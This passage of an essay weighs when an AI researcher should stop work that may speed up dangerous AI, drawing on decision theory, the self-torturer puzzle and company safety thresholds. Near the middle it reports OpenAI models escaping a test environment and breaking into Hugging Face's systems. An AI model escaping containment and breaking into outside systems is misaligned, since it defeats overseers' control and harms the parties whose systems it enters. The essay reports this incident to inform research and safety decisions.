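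Best guesses cause a similar problem. If she thinks q is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the average is about 1 in 200, which is higher than the 1 in 1,000 she might choose as a compromise. The inputs q and d may also rise together, because an unusually good procedure is more likely to spread to large models and will have a bigger effect when it does. Multiplying their averages then gives too low an answer.

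The same reasoning applies to the safety gain. Most safety projects achieve little, and a few may achieve a great deal. If a researcher includes unlikely, extreme outcomes in s but only the typical outcome in q × d, or the reverse, she has decided the answer before comparing them.

### One in three million

By this arithmetic, the fog researcher should give up a detector that would probably save lives, because there is about a one-in-three-million chance that her project makes the difference between catastrophe and survival. Many people take this as a sign that the method has broken down.

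In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to use magic to give the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. But 1,000 quadrillion days multiplied by that chance is 100 happy days, which is worth more to him than the wallet, so he hands it over. Because Pascal always values twice as many days twice as much, the mugger can overcome any amount of doubt by raising the offer.

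In Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger with no magical powers asks for a pint of beer in a pub, appealing to the minute chance that such everyday acts affect the future of humanity. This is uncomfortably close to the fog researcher's situation. One difference is that she can describe, step by step, how a better training procedure would make dangerous AI arrive sooner, whereas nobody has any idea whether buying the pint is more likely to improve the future or worsen it.

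One response is to treat very small chances as zero, however much is at stake, as Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He considers the cut-off "subjective within reason". According to the summary of Kosonen's paper, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because a man of 56 had that chance of dying on a given day and most such men don't think about it. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason.

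One in a thousand is above both of the proposed numbers. People take a risk of that size seriously elsewhere, for instance when a surgeon mentions it before an operation, so she can't ignore the problem on the basis of q alone. But the chance that her project decides whether there is a catastrophe is one in three million, which is below both numbers. That chance is small mainly because six days are unlikely to matter, though very occasionally a safety fix that would have been ready in time comes too late.

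Monton's rule leads to opposite conclusions depending on which of the two numbers the fog researcher compares with the cut-off, and that depends on how she describes the risk. This is a standard objection to the rule, and Barrington (2022) lists several others in *Deontological decision theory*. Someone who ignores all chances below a cut-off has no reason to prefer a risk a thousand times smaller to one just under the cut-off, or to care how bad the outcome would be. If the fog researcher ignored her risk for this reason, she would have no reason to hold her procedure back, even if she lost nothing by doing so.

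A researcher who ignores harms below a certain probability has to apply the same cut-off to safety gains, rather than counting those at their expected value. An alignment researcher whose project has a 5% chance of cutting risk by 7 in a million has only about a one in three million chance of making the difference. If she ignores the harm because it is so unlikely, she must also ignore the benefit, and then she loses the argument for doing the project. For her, discounting small probabilities changes the comparison little, because it shrinks both sides.

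The fog researcher is in a different position, because her work is fairly likely to help and unlikely to cause harm. Suppose her detector has an even chance of saving 1,000 people. Expected value then favours stopping (500 lives saved against 2,600 lost), while a rule that ignores final outcomes less likely than 1 in 10,000 favours going ahead, so her decision depends on which theory is right.

### Should she ignore it?

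*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues against ignoring tiny chances. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is always better than a modest benefit for certain. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can save one person from malaria or pay for research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. He admits that his own intuition is to save the person, but he doesn't trust it. Intuition seems to fail even at chances of 1%, which would make it poor evidence about a chance of one in three million. In one experiment he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure themselves against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

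His more ambitious argument is that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to accept something worse. A simplified version, which follows one that Kosonen presents in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, goes like this. You can either create one happy life for certain, or take a 10% chance of creating 11. Meanwhile, on a distant planet that you can't affect, there is a 10% chance of no happy lives and a 9% chance of each number from 1 to 10. Your gamble happens to pay off exactly when the planet has none. These are the chances for the total number of happy lives:

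| Total | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble is better because it moves one percentage point of probability from the worst result to the best. If a planet that you can't affect should make no difference to your choice, the gamble must also be better when there is no such planet. The same argument works with a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives, or with any smaller chance and a larger prize. So people who prefer the certain option must either let a distant planet influence what they do on Earth or prefer a clearly worse set of chances. Wilkinson makes a related point about ancient Egypt, which can't be relevant either.

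This is a strong argument, but fanaticism has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how attractive each step towards it can be. As Kosonen retells their story, the devil visits someone who has a year to live and offers ten happy years with probability 0.999. Next he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Every trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a tenth of a percent. Someone who refuses at any point turns down a vastly larger prize to avoid a trivial increase in risk, but after 50,000 trades, the chance of surviving is less than 1 in 10²¹. Kosonen also points out that the principles behind the argument about the planet contradict each other when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. She concludes that the debate is unresolved.

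Kosonen's paper imagines an approaching asteroid and many possible defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. If everyone ignores small chances, nobody launches anything, although launching all the defences would almost certainly stop the asteroid. In AI research, small risks can add up in the same way. If 10,000 researchers each did one project a year for 30 years, and each project raised the probability of catastrophe by one in three million, the total increase would be about ten percentage points. A commenter on the summary objects that a researcher controls only her own project and, if she cares only about consequences, should look only at the consequences of her own options. This is a serious theoretical objection to the asteroid argument, but it gives her no reason to ignore small chances, because her own choice still changes the probability of catastrophe by one in three million.

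She may also not be able to know such numbers at all. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round them to zero. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives a reason against rounding, which is that a tiny estimate is only as trustworthy as the reasoning behind it. Suppose she has an argument that q is one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and q is really 1 in 100. Her overall estimate should then be about 1 in 2,000. She would be wrong to round q to zero merely because she can't see how her procedure would spread, since inventors often fail to foresee this. Rounding is more reasonable for risks that nobody can connect to her work by any mechanism.

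### Would a precautionary rule be better?

Because these numbers are so uncertain, she might prefer a simple rule that requires no estimate of q, d or h: do nothing that could contribute to a catastrophe until someone has shown that it is safe. Taken literally, this rule forbids both pursuing a safety project and giving it up, because giving it up could also contribute to a catastrophe and nobody can show that doing so is safe.

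Another cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But the worst outcome is human extinction whether or not she does the project, so this rule doesn't help her choose.

Very strict safety standards can also harm people. Grace mentions that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She uses the ban to show that societies often slow down valuable technologies out of caution. It may also have led to deaths that a vaccine would have prevented, although nobody knows how soon an effective one would have come without the ban. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, criticises some of its advocates for demanding something like a formal proof of safety before AI development continues. Other dangers accumulate during the wait, so at some point waiting longer does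 more harm than good.

A more sensible kind of precaution keeps the formula but changes how she uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities and risk aversion among the main challenges to standard expected utility theory. If she has only ranges for her inputs, she gets a range for the harm, from 0.33 to 49 in a million in the two cases at the start. A project that cuts risk by more than 49 in a million on average passes the expected-value test wherever the harm falls in that range, and one that cuts it by less than 0.33 in a million fails. Between those limits, expected value gives no answer until she chooses particular numbers, while under a precautionary rule she holds back.

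That rule would stop much safety research. The average $1 million project, at 0.5 in a million, falls near the bottom of the range. But few projects warrant such a wide range. RLHF was unusually influential, yet it seems to have advanced the field by somewhere between days and two months. It is therefore reasonable to fear a 1 in 100 chance of a 180-day advance only from research that could make large models substantially cheaper or better to train. The fog researcher's procedure might belong in that category, but a study of how often existing detectors miss people in fog does not.

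Some bias towards caution is still justified. She wants to do the project, so she will probably overestimate r and s and underestimate q, as David Krueger suspected researchers in general do. She could correct for this by requiring the benefit to be, say, ten times the harm, though any figure is arbitrary. A better reason for caution is that some of her choices are easier to reverse than others. If she delays publication by three months to try her procedure on a small language model, and it does nothing there, she has lost three months but can replace a guess about q with some evidence. If she publishes first and the procedure turns out to work, she can't take it back.

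## When should a researcher stop if every step is small?

A researcher works on dozens of projects over a career, and each one usually starts where the last one ended. The fog researcher might first tune a detector for fog, then adapt it to rain and snow. Next she might extend her training procedure to any kind of damaged image, then to video, then to text with missing words. Ten years later, she is using the procedure to help a company train language models. She would have refused that job at the start, but she can't say during which project she changed her mind.

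Before each project, she might have reasoned like this:

1. This project adds only a negligible risk.
2. Nothing marks it as the project that makes the total dangerous.
3. A researcher has a reason to stop only if her next project adds more than a negligible risk, or if something marks it as the dangerous one.
4. Therefore she has no reason to stop now.

The argument applies equally before every project, so she never stops, even though the projects together may add a serious risk. The flaw depends on what "negligible" means. If it means zero, premise 1 is false, because even one chance in three million counts in an expected-value calculation. If it only means small, premise 3 is doubtful, because small risks add up.

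### Quinn's self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) described a similar trap in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one setting, and he gets $10,000 for every turn. He can never turn it back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but he knows how the higher ones feel, because at the start of each week he may try out different settings before the dial returns to its place. By setting 1,000 he has earned $10 million, and White (2017) notes that he would give it all back to have the device turned off.

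His preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. Such preferences are irrational under the standard theory of rational choice. Yet each one looks sensible, since it seems foolish to turn down $10,000 to avoid a pain he can't feel.

If the thousand turns together do the self-torturer more harm than good, and the total is just the sum of the turns, then at least one turn does more harm than good by itself. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman recount Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy's explanation of how this is possible when he can't feel the difference any single turn makes. If he described each setting many times, in different orders, he might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. The higher setting would then be slightly worse on average,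 even if he never noticed the difference.

Tenenbaum and Raffman don't accept this as a solution, because anyone offered just a single turn should surely take the money. They compare the man's situation to writing a book. The author could skip any one afternoon of work and still finish, but she can't skip them all. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a vague project like this requires enough work overall and permits the author to work on any given afternoon, even if she would rather read the newspaper. In the same way, the self-torturer's wish for a life fairly free of pain permits him to stop, even though one more turn would pay. If he goes all the way to 1,000, he has been irrational overall, even though no single turn was irrational.

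In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson thinks the standard theory can handle the puzzle, which he treats as a version of the paradox of the heap (the sorites). Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet if you keep removing grains, you end up without a heap. Most philosophers agree that "one grain never makes the difference" is false somewhere, although nobody can say where. Elson argues that "the next turn is always worth it" is false in the same way.

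He makes up exact values to show the structure. The money is worth 5 units per turn, and the pain at setting n subtracts about 1.333ⁿ units.

| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.7 | 32.3 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.6 | 31.4 |
| 15 | 75 | 74.6 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 80 | 99.4 | −19.4 |

With these values he should stop at 10. Real people don't have such exact preferences, so the best setting becomes a vague range, and Elson advises picking any point inside it. The table also shows why an arbitrary choice does little harm. Stopping one setting too early or too late loses less than one unit, while stopping six settings too late loses more than fifty.

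Elson's account suits research better than Tenenbaum and Raffman's, because most of the harm a researcher worries about falls on other people and adds up whether or not anyone notices it. On his view, there is probably a project she should have refused, and not knowing which one doesn't excuse her for refusing none. Tenenbaum and Raffman permit her to stop, but that gives her little guidance if she wants to continue.

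Quinn's solution was to decide on a stopping point and keep to it. According to *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, he held that a reasonable strategy still binds someone who correctly foresaw how tempting it would be to abandon it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a man who planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26 has done nothing irrational, since he is richer and feels no worse. The philosopher Michael Bratman had already defended such plans by arguing that a man who passes 25 has little reason to think he would keep to any later limit. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a rational person could simply stop later. That is true of a perfectly rational person, but the rest of us make plans because, as people who have broken diets know, we may not stop later.

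### Where research differs

A researcher can't take back a published result, just as the self-torturer can't turn down the dial. She is also rewarded for each step, with something like a paper or a grant. But he suffers the pain himself, whereas most of the people her work might harm get none of the rewards. He can also try setting 1,000 before he starts, while she can't try out a world with dangerous AI and then come back.

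Her risk may not build up gradually either. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider two ways smoking could cause cancer. If damage accumulates in the lungs, at some point another cigarette may no longer be worth it. If each cigarette instead carries the same small, independent chance of a harmful mutation, the thousandth is as good a bet as the first. Someone who maximises expected value should then smoke either always or never, which Tenenbaum and Raffman find hard to believe.

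Suppose each of a researcher's projects carries a small chance of a breakthrough. If the odds, harms and benefits stayed the same, a project worth doing once would be worth doing thirty times. But they probably won't stay the same. Companies now adopt ideas faster than they used to, and a lost day of preparation may matter more when dangerous systems are close. The researcher therefore learns little about when to stop by counting her projects, and should look instead for changes in the odds, harms and benefits.

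The biggest difference from someone turning a dial alone is that thousands of other people are also advancing AI capabilities. Progress continues even while a researcher is on holiday, so she can choose how much she adds to it but not the level at which it stops.

Other people also affect what a researcher regards as normal. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine an amnesiac self-torturer who has forgotten his earlier turns of the dial and doesn't expect any more. He seems rational at every step but ends up in agony. A research field is a little like him, because each new group of students starts at the current setting and has never known a lower one.

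### Waiting for a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the danger will never be obvious. He was writing about people who wanted to postpone safety work until AGI looked close, but his argument applies equally to a researcher who plans to stop only once the danger is obvious.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people were less afraid of fire than of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker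 evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment. He expects no such alarm for AGI, only evidence that is "always going to be arguable".

Yudkowsky also argues that experts can't feel a breakthrough coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky chose this example because it supports his point, and he admits that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. But he thinks the two situations feel the same to the experts. AI researchers work on problems that are difficult with this year's tools, so they will find their work difficult until the breakthrough happens.

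Small steps are a serious problem for the fog researcher because she can truthfully describe her work as ordinary at every stage of her career. She is training networks on damaged data, as she has always done, and most of her experiments fail.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that developers now measure some of the warning signs. In 2026, OpenAI tested how well Astra, a model still in development, could attack computer systems. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. On a newer set of flaws, it also found and used two that nobody had known about. OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the highest danger threshold in its safety policy, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release. These test results and OpenAI's response to them are much closer to a fire alarm than anything that existed in 2017.

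Whether the threshold had been crossed was still arguable, though. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought this incident might already have crossed it, and that OpenAI had not confirmed this. The tests also measure whole models, not the research ideas that go into them, so a researcher can learn from them that dangerous capabilities are already high, but not whether her next project will raise them.

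### If-then commitments

Companies wrote such thresholds to avoid deciding under pressure. METR helped develop the idea in 2023, and its policy director explains it in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). A company names abilities it isn't yet prepared to handle, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. If a model has one of these abilities, the company commits to having certain safeguards in place, and to not developing more powerful models until those safeguards are in place.

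People don't need to agree about timelines to accept such a commitment. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept it, because it won't constrain their work for decades if they are right. Painter has also seen companies hire more safety and security staff because of such commitments, since missing safeguards could one day delay their products.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. At "High", OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model. At "Critical", it must also have them during development, and it promises to "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards that meet a Critical standard. One Critical sign for self-improvement is that, for several months, AI has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024.

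*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, criticises that threshold as too late and impossible to measure. The post recommends stopping when AI has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. It also objects to what it calls an escape hatch in the framework, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to disclose the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more careful than the competitor.

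Anthropic's policy has changed more. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if the model's abilities were well below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July and centres on safety goals and regular risk reports, with recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section. In a public log, Anthropic (2026) also states that it remains free to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it.

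The log also shows that thresholds become harder to apply as models approach them. In February, Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Painter had predicted this difficulty a year earlier. METR had designed research tasks that take human experts eight hours, and models were already doing about as well as people do in the first two hours. A company can no longer show that its models are incapable once it runs out of tasks they fail.

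### What OpenAI did at its threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. That is a sensible way to apply a threshold, because a company that waits for certainty will act too late.

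OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models. The largest planned training run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August. Four days later, it formally declared Astra to be at the Critical level, judged its safeguards good enough, and said it would release the model soon.

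OpenAI can fairly say that it did roughly what it had promised, since it strengthened its safeguards before resuming. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But OpenAI had written the standard itself, and it took only 25 days to decide both that Astra had reached it and that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August. OpenAI also says that it began the two-week pause because of the Hugging Face break-in, so an accident seems to have slowed it down at least as much as the threshold did.

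The fog researcher can copy this by setting a limit before she knows the result and treating "I can't rule it out" as reaching it. She should also write down what would allow her to resume, which OpenAI had largely left open. She lacks a company's testing staff and the public attention that makes a broken promise embarrassing, but she can drop a project without explaining it to investors.

### Stop conditions written in advance

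The fog researcher can test for spillover by training the same network with and without her procedure. Before she starts developing it, she could write down a rule such as "If the procedure reaches the old accuracy on ImageNet with at least 30% less data, or clearly improves a small language model, I will stop developing it and show it only to my outside reader until we have agreed what to do."

The researcher has to write down her limit early because her standards will probably change once she has a result to be proud of. The choice of 30% is arbitrary, but Elson's table suggests that the exact number matters less than having a limit at all.

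Small steps can get around this limit. If four successive projects each cut the data needed by 25%, none of them reaches the limit, but together they cut the data needed by 68%, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. The researcher should therefore compare each new version with her original network, not with the previous version. She could also avoid the limit by never running the test, so she should agree to run it before she writes a paper.

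She needs a separate condition for misuse. For example, she might decide not to release the trained detector if an arms company asks for it or offers to pay for the work. This condition helps only if it is met before release, as Joseph Redmon found with YOLO.

She can base a third condition on the state of the field. For example, she could decide to give up work on training efficiency if a leading company declares a model Critical for self-improvement. This takes into account other researchers' steps as well as her own. But she would be relying on the company to notice the capability and disclose it, and if the critics of OpenAI's threshold are right, the announcement would come too late. An earlier sign would be safer, such as AI agents reproducing her last project without help.

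### A review date

The researcher could also schedule a review of her work every six months, whether or not anything seems wrong. Otherwise she will think about stopping mainly when a project is going badly, which is when it is least dangerous.

Yudkowsky offers a good exercise for this question. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. The panelists, who had been calling AGI distant, fell silent. Two eventually answered. One predicted that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Programs scored between 50 and 60% at the time, and within months someone reported a score of up to 70%.

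The fog researcher could write down what she is confident nobody will achieve by her next review. Perhaps she expects that no drone company will sell a system that reliably finds people in fog, and that no agent will find her training procedure when given only the problem. If she is wrong, she should pause until she understands why.

Her answers may drift, partly for reasons unrelated to evidence. Yudkowsky cites a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at all work. Those asked about "occupations" gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years, while those asked about "tasks" gave the same chance within 44 years. A commenter suggests that the first group gave later dates because they had just answered questions about particular jobs. The survey shows how much wording can matter, though not that anyone's opinion changed, since the two groups were different people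 answering at the same time. She should therefore copy her questions word for word from one review to the next.

An unchanged answer isn't necessarily a sign of denial, either. Another commenter gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, it is correct to expect 20 more. She could reasonably say "probably not soon" at every review and still be caught unprepared, so she should also ask what she would regret not having done if it happened before the next review.

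It is harder to decide when a researcher should change her own rules for stopping. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and some of the changes only clarified the wording. A researcher will also learn things that justify a change, and a rule she can never relax may force her to abandon harmless work. But people find good reasons for what they want to do. As a reasonable compromise, she could tighten a rule immediately but relax it only at the next review, with a written explanation.

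### A reader who can object

A researcher could give her stop conditions and test results to someone outside the project and agree that, if this person objects, she will wait a month and answer the objection in writing before continuing. Painter wants something similar for companies, because a company can publish long evaluations that no independent expert checks.

The reader should understand the researcher's work but gain nothing from it, which rules out her co-authors and probably her head of department. Suitable readers are hard to find in a small field. The researcher may be tempted to choose a friend who will agree with her, and even a good reader may misjudge an unfamiliar method. Sharing an unpublished procedure also creates some of the risk she is trying to avoid.

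Latané and Darley found that people in a room filling with smoke were less likely to report it when others stayed calm. Similarly, if a researcher seems relaxed about her work, the person reading it may relax too, and each may take the other's calm as evidence that there is no danger. The reader should therefore write down a judgment before hearing hers.

She can still ignore the objection, since nobody can force her to wait. Companies can ignore objections too. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff advises leadership on whether the company's safeguards are good enough, and leadership can reject that advice.

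## Should one researcher hold back when others will not?

The fog researcher can set her own stop conditions, but other groups and companies will carry on. If she shelves her training procedure and someone else publishes a similar one in the spring, she has given up a useful project for a few months' delay. People who worry about AI have argued for years about whether such a sacrifice makes sense. Most of them have in mind someone who works at a frontier AI company or is thinking of joining one, where a single person may do more harm and more good.

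### The request to stop

In *Request*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asks the people who do it to stop. He expects everyone to die if developers build AGI before they understand what they are doing. He doesn't want the work to stop forever, because he thinks humanity has to build AGI eventually. He also exempts alignment researchers who sometimes advance capabilities as a by-product and regret it, although he would make some of their trade-offs differently.

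The commenter M. Y. Zuo thought the request was pointless because every reader would claim the exemption. Someone replied that plenty of people think advancing capabilities is good and do it openly. Another reader agreed that the exemption gives people a handy excuse, but still expected the request to have a substantial effect.

The fog researcher could use this excuse. She calls her project safety work, and she could truthfully describe the training procedure as a by-product of detecting pedestrians. But Soares's request concerns work that people do "directly and purposefully", so she can ask whether she is developing the procedure further than the detector needs. She would be if she extended it to text with missing words, which would not help detect pedestrians.

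A harder case in the replies concerns ARC Evals, the group that became METR, which tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. One commenter suspected that OpenAI's published account of the tests had inspired AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue goals by itself. The commenter guessed that this made no more than a few weeks' difference, because others were building similar tools. The commenter also thought the tests were well worth doing. Soares replied that he was not asking people to avoid every action that might advance capabilities.

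Conjecture, a London AI safety company, was less lenient in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which addresses alignment researchers who advance capabilities on purpose because they think it will help alignment. Conjecture accepts that this could be right in extreme circumstances, as stealing could be, but expects the same unusually good evidence we would expect from someone who says that a particular theft is necessary. Advancing capabilities brings money, papers and prestige, so people put far more effort into finding arguments for it than against it. A merely plausible argument therefore proves little, because somebody would probably have found one even if the conclusion were false. Any group can also go ahead without asking the others, so more of this work will happen than the field as a whole would choose.

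The argument about incentives is good, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of how much a project speeds up the field. But a researcher can't tell from it how heavily to discount what she hears, and people may be biased in the other direction too. A critic of withdrawal, whose essay is discussed below, thinks worried researchers fear making things worse more than they value making them better. On this view, they accept an uncertain story about how a paper could do harm but distrust an equally uncertain story about how it could help. Both biases probably exist in different people. Someone with a lucrative job offer should worry more about the bias Conjecture describes, while a student who has dropped several projects out of fear should worry more about being too cautious.

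Conjecture's argument about growth is weaker. Its authors draw AI progress as an exponential curve and claim that a small push early on can bring catastrophe significantly closer. Suppose capability grows like this:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(gt)

A discovery that raises capability by a fraction b brings every later level forward by the same amount of time:

ln(1 + b) / g

At 2.5-fold growth a year, a discovery that adds a 10% gain brings the first dangerous system forward by 38 days, whether it comes one year or ten years before that system. The absolute gap between progress with and without the discovery widens over time, but the lead remains 38 days. An early discovery does extra harm only if it also speeds up later progress, for instance by attracting investors, as ChatGPT did.

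Conjecture also answers Paul Christiano's argument that holding back now leads to a faster and more abrupt rush later. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a language model, knew the trick for a few years before most researchers did. Once it became public, companies began training models to reason this way. Conjecture concludes that the delay slowed progress drastically. That seems plausible for the years when few people knew the trick, and the delay required no coordination. But Christiano would also have predicted the companies' quick response afterwards.

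### "If I don't, someone else will"

Researchers who continue such work often say their own contribution makes no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagines a hundred hungry bandits who find a hundred villagers at lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, he has plainly robbed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers lose just as much, but every bandit can say he took only one bean from anyone. Glover answers by dividing the harm. Each bean is a hundredth of a lunch, so a bandit who takes a hundred beans has still taken the equivalent of one lunch.

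In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a case in which each person's contribution to a harm is too small to feel. A thousand torturers each used to turn up the current on a single victim a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up the current once for all thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference one torturer makes, yet they all end up in the same agony as before. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

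These examples show why a researcher's contribution can matter even when it is small. If 10,000 researchers together cause a dangerous system to arrive a year earlier, none of them can dismiss her share just because of its size.

"Someone else will do it" is a different excuse, and a better one. The bandits and the torturers all act, but when people want the same job, the second person acts only if the first refuses. If the second would do exactly the same work, refusing prevents no harm, however the harm is divided among the people involved.

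Bernard Williams (1973) gives a famous example of this kind in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can take a job at a laboratory developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will push the research along faster. Williams thought utilitarians would have to tell George to take the job, and he objected that they leave out George's special responsibility for what he himself does. Glover discussed a similar idea and named it after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to let them come in through him.

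An absolute rule against taking part in wrongful work is hard to accept, because George would have to refuse the job even if he could use it to delay the weapons by ten years. Avoiding such work is more plausible as one consideration among several. Most people think it is worse to sell a murderer a gun than to fail to stop another dealer from selling him one. A researcher can reasonably give some weight to staying out of work she thinks is wrong, as long as she doesn't assume that doing so protects anyone.

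Few researchers are quite in George's position, because their replacements would rarely do the same work at the same time. The formula for weighing harm against safety accounts for this with c, the share of a speed-up that is due to the researcher. If c is 0.2, a researcher can say "someone else will do it" about four fifths of the harm, but she still has to justify the rest.

### The case against withdrawal

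The fullest argument against individual restraint is *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a LessWrong essay from October 2023. The essay leaves open how valuable a slower pace would be, but argues that people who withdraw one by one slow progress very little and give up a great deal. It distinguishes three kinds of withdrawal.

| Withdrawal from | Example | Cost, according to the author |
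|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Refusing to work for a company that builds frontier models | The people who build those models care less about the risk |
| Alignment research | Keeping results secret, or avoiding topics such as interpretability | Researchers learn less from one another, and companies can't use the results |
| AI in general | Refusing to fund an AI start-up or build an app | Fewer people there take the risk seriously when they decide how to use AI |

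The author gives most space to the first kind. Companies that worry about AI risk hire alignment researchers, so if the worried people left, there would be fewer jobs in a field that already had too few for its qualified applicants. The remaining researchers would lose access to computing power, the newest models and the know-how of the people who build them. They would also lose credibility. In 2023, hundreds of experts signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction, and its organisers listed famous AI researchers first. The author points out that outsiders call capabilities research "AI research", so if everyone who is worried avoids it, governments that ask AI experts for advice will hear that there is no problem.

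One commenter thought the point about credibility was backwards, because people trust Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, professors who warn about AI, partly because they do not work for a leading AI company. The author replied that both men had become known by publishing the kind of research that worried students now feel they should avoid. Both points seem right, since a person can earn a reputation through AI research and then gain trust by being independent. The commenter added that discouraging worried people from AI research would take decades to have a large effect, and expected dangerous AI sooner. The author thought the effect would come faster, but conceded that the best-known researchers had all been in the field for decades. A student who expects dangerous AI within five years therefore has little reason to enter the field for the authority it might eventually give her.

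Another reader thought the author treated expert opinion as too fixed. If many able people decided that capabilities research was a bad idea, their decision would change what experts believe. They could also gain influence in other ways, such as working on AI governance or founding a charity.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, agreed that the downsides were real but rejected blanket rules. He said that someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should later check what she is actually working on, whether she has argued for anything, and whether her colleagues are changing her mind in ways she would not endorse. The author answered that most people would do far more good if they stopped worrying about timelines altogether. Byrnes called that a really bad plan, because some actions bring AI much closer for a tiny gain in safety, and a person who has resolved not to think about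 timelines will not notice which ones. He is right, but judging each case is hard. Byrnes says his own decisions about publishing are stressful and that he will never know whether he got them right.

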